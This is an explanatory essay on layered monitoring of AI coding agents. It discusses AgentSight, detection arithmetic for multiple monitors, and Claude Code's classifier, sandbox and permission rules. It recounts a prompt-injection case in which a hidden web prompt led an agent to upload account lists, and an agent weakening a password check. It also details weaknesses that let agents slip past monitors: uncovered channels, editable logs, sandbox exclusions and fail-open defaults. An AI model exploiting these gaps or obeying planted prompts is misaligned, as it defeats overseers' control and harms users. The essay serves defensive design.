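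A mismatch between what an agent announced and what its programs did is therefore evidence in itself. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends flagging such mismatches and using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

A mismatch doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the tests may fetch sample data that the developer forgot about. A harmful action can also produce a match, as it did when the agent announced an edit to `login.py` and then weakened the password check in that file.

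### AgentSight

AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built to monitor coding agents, joins the two kinds of record automatically. It runs on the agent's machine but outside the agent's code, and uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. Some of its probes attach to the functions that encrypt and decrypt the agent's traffic, so AgentSight gets the prompts and the model's replies as plain text. Others record when a program starts, opens a file or makes a connection. A filter in the kernel discards events from programs the agent didn't start.

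AgentSight then uses three clues to link the model's replies to these events:

- **Descent:** if the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, the compiler's actions trace back to the agent.
- **Timing:** an event soon after a reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, probably has something to do with it.
- **Content:** a file name, web address or command in the reply may turn up again in a system call.

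These clues don't definitively establish what caused what, although Zheng and colleagues say they do. Two things can happen within half a second of each other by coincidence, and a script can work out a file name that never appeared in any reply. Descent is the strongest clue, but it shows only that one of the agent's programs acted, not which reply led to the action.

Finally, a second language model, instructed to act as a security analyst, reads the linked record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

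In the main case study, the researchers told an agent to download and build a program. The project's instructions led to a web page where a hidden prompt got the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, as if the build required it. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, from the web page to the upload, and merged 521 events into 37. The analyst model classified the sequence as an attack with high confidence because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

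The other two case studies involved no attack. In one, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments despite the error message. In the other, six coding agents delayed each other because they needed the same files. AgentSight may be as useful for finding waste as for finding attacks.

The case studies show that the method can work, but not how often. Zheng and colleagues tried one attack and didn't measure how many harmless sessions the analyst model would flag.

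The AgentSight paper reports the slowdown on three coding tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for exploring a project, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. With so few runs, some of that could be chance, but the slowdown is clearly small.

It is small partly because AgentSight only observes the agent, which keeps running while the analyst model reads the record. In the case study, the list of accounts had therefore already left the machine when the verdict arrived. A late verdict can still be used to end the session or to help an investigator learn what happened. To prevent the upload, some component would have to hold the connection until it had a verdict, as AgentBouncer does, making the agent wait.

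### What would three monitors catch?

Suppose a company runs three monitors, each of which misses 20% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one monitor doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The chance that all three miss a harmful action is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that 10% of harmful actions use a channel that none of the monitors covers. The total miss rate becomes

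0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or about 10.7%.

Almost all of the remaining misses come from the one channel that none of the three monitors covers. Adding a fourth monitor on the same channels as the others would lower the miss rate only to about 10.1%, while extending the existing three to the missing channel would bring it back to 0.8%.

The company also has to decide how many monitors must flag an action before it blocks the action.

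| Monitors that must flag the action | Harmful actions missed, all channels covered | Harmful actions missed, 10% on an uncovered channel | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.8% | 10.7% | About 297 |
| At least two | 10.4% | 19.4% | About 3 |
| All three | 48.8% | 53.9% | About 0.01 |

Requiring all three monitors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but it cuts detection to 0.8³, or 51.2%, even with every channel covered. Requiring two looks like a good compromise because it removes about 99% of the false alarms and still detects almost 90% of the harm.

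However, a vote only makes sense among monitors that could all have detected the action. A tool-call monitor had nothing to flag when `validate_patch` deleted a system file, so requiring its agreement would have guaranteed a miss. Monitors at different layers should usually be able to block an action alone, so it is important that each raises few false alarms.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

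Real monitors are seldom independent. Suppose that a fifth of harmful actions look exactly like the user's task, and that all three monitors miss those and detect everything else. Each monitor still misses 20% of harmful actions, and using all three together doesn't lower that figure. The combined miss rate of real monitors will usually lie between 0.8% and 20%. Nobody can calculate it from the monitors' separate scores, so the company has to test them together on the same actions.

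The two-stage classifier in Claude Code's auto mode shows how this can happen. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage, which rechecks only the calls that the first stage flags, cut the share of harmless calls that the classifier blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

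This is a sensible trade for a tool that people use all day. But the two stages receive the same input apart from the final instruction, so the second can't supply a fact that the first lacked. It also can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through, because it never receives that action.

Monitors that receive different inputs are less likely to make the same mistakes. Anthropic scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and its action classifier doesn't receive those outputs. A malicious web page would have to get past the scan and then lead the agent to an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic considers this significantly harder than getting past either one alone, which is plausible, but it gives no measurement of the two combined. An attacker who prepares for both can reduce the benefit. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites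 research in which attacks were developed separately against a model and its guard, then got past the two together.

Monitors can also share a weak point outside themselves, such as a log they all rely on. If the agent can edit that log, a single change can mislead every monitor. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

### Start with the channels

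The arithmetic suggests an order for the work:

1. List the channels through which the agent can affect anything.
2. Remove those that the task doesn't need.
3. Enforce firm limits where the effects occur.
4. Use the higher layers to judge whether the remaining actions serve the user's purpose.

Each step makes the next one easier. A classifier helps little if the agent can act through a channel the classifier doesn't cover, and it has fewer decisions to make if the designer has already removed most of the dangerous options. The first three steps mainly help meet the coverage, reading and timing conditions that a single choke point would have to satisfy, and the last one addresses the lack of information.

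The list has to include indirect routes. In the Hugging Face incident, the shared package service sent requests out, but agents in separate sandboxes could also all write to it and so use it to communicate with each other. A list of each agent's direct connections would not have included that channel.

According to Anthropic's product documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not Claude's own file tools or the user's MCP servers. Anthropic therefore considers the sandbox alone insufficient for an agent that works unattended, and recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary.

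For the second step, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, for only as long as it needs it. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which many companies already ignore. The guidance reflects what the six security agencies consider prudent, and it doesn't report tests of how well its measures work.

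Some things are simple to remove from an agent's reach. If a user forbids a whole tool in Claude Code, the model no longer receives that tool's description and can't call it. An optional setting also keeps secrets out of the sandbox by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of a real password. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the password only in requests to approved addresses, so a program that leaks the placeholder doesn't reveal the password.

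### Firm limits and judgement

Claude Code's permission rules and its sandbox set limits at different layers. The permission rules apply before a tool runs. Claude Code checks rules that deny a call first, then rules that ask the user, then rules that allow it, so a narrow exception can't override a broad ban. For shell commands, the rules match the text the model wrote. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", because a command written differently can start the same program without matching the rule. Similarly, a ban on reading a file doesn't stop a Python script from opening it.

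A permission rule can allow or forbid `make test`, but it doesn't control what the four hundred tests do once they start. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the running programs, so the sandbox limits which files and network addresses each test can reach, however the command is worded.

Neither can judge whether the user wanted a permitted action, so the classifier has to. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads that the default rules would allow. But it has to find that sentence in the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear if Claude Code removes the sentence when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a permission rule for a hard guarantee and says that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In general, a limit that a user can state exactly belongs in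 a rule or a sandbox, and the classifier should handle the rest.

### Layers that inform each other

The layers work better when they pass information to each other. When auto mode and the sandbox are both on, the agent lists any extra addresses each command needs, and the classifier reviews the list together with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those addresses for that command only and refuses connections to any other address that isn't already allowed.

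This goes further than AgentSight because the agent's announcement limits what its programs can do. A test that tries to contact an unannounced server gets an error, so nobody has to read a report afterwards. The main weakness is that the sandbox's proxy normally checks only the destination's name, not the encrypted contents. A program could still leak data to an approved address, which is why Anthropic warns against approving sites as broad as github.com.

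Claude Code handles the BUILD_DIR problem in a similar way. By default, the classifier blocks a command that deletes a whole folder if the command names the folder with a variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can try again with the actual path written out. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code also checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

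Layers can also weaken each other. In one of the sandbox's two modes, Claude Code stops asking the user about most sandboxed commands because the sandbox is meant to contain them. If a user writes a rule that lets a certain command run without asking, and that command fails inside the sandbox, the same rule approves a second attempt outside it. The rule can therefore remove both the user's review and the sandbox.

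They also fail differently. In auto mode, if Anthropic's server is reviewing actions and returns no verdict on one, Claude Code refuses that action, so the review fails closed. The sandbox, which is off by default, fails open. If a user has turned it on and it can't start, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless someone has changed a setting. A company that counts both as layers of protection should find out what happens when each one fails.

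### What it costs

The most obvious drawback is delay, because each classifier check adds a model call before the action can start. This mainly affects shell commands and network requests. On some accounts, the customer also pays for the extra tokens.

Maintenance may be a bigger burden. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither do most database clients. Users can exclude these programs from the sandbox, but they then run with all of the user's permissions. If an excluded program also runs a file that the agent can edit, the agent can use it to get around the sandbox. Every exclusion is another channel that should go on the list from the first step, but a hurried developer may not add it.

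Combined monitoring also collects a lot of private information. AgentSight's record puts every prompt and reply in plain text next to the files and addresses that the agent used. If the agent handles customer complaints, the record would include them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends logging prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, but warns that agent systems attract attackers because they gather so much sensitive data in one place. Detailed logs create a second store of such data. They can also be so long and repetitive that the important events are hard to find.

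Monitors also block legitimate actions, and even a false-positive rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task, which can involve hundreds of tool calls. If 200 calls each have a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. Claude Code reduces the disruption by telling the agent when it has blocked an action, so the agent can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

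Human approval is also an expensive layer, and a weak one when people get too many requests, as the near-automatic approvals by Claude Code's users suggest. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners would require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where a mistake would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records. They want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. People are more likely to read each request properly if the list of actions is short.
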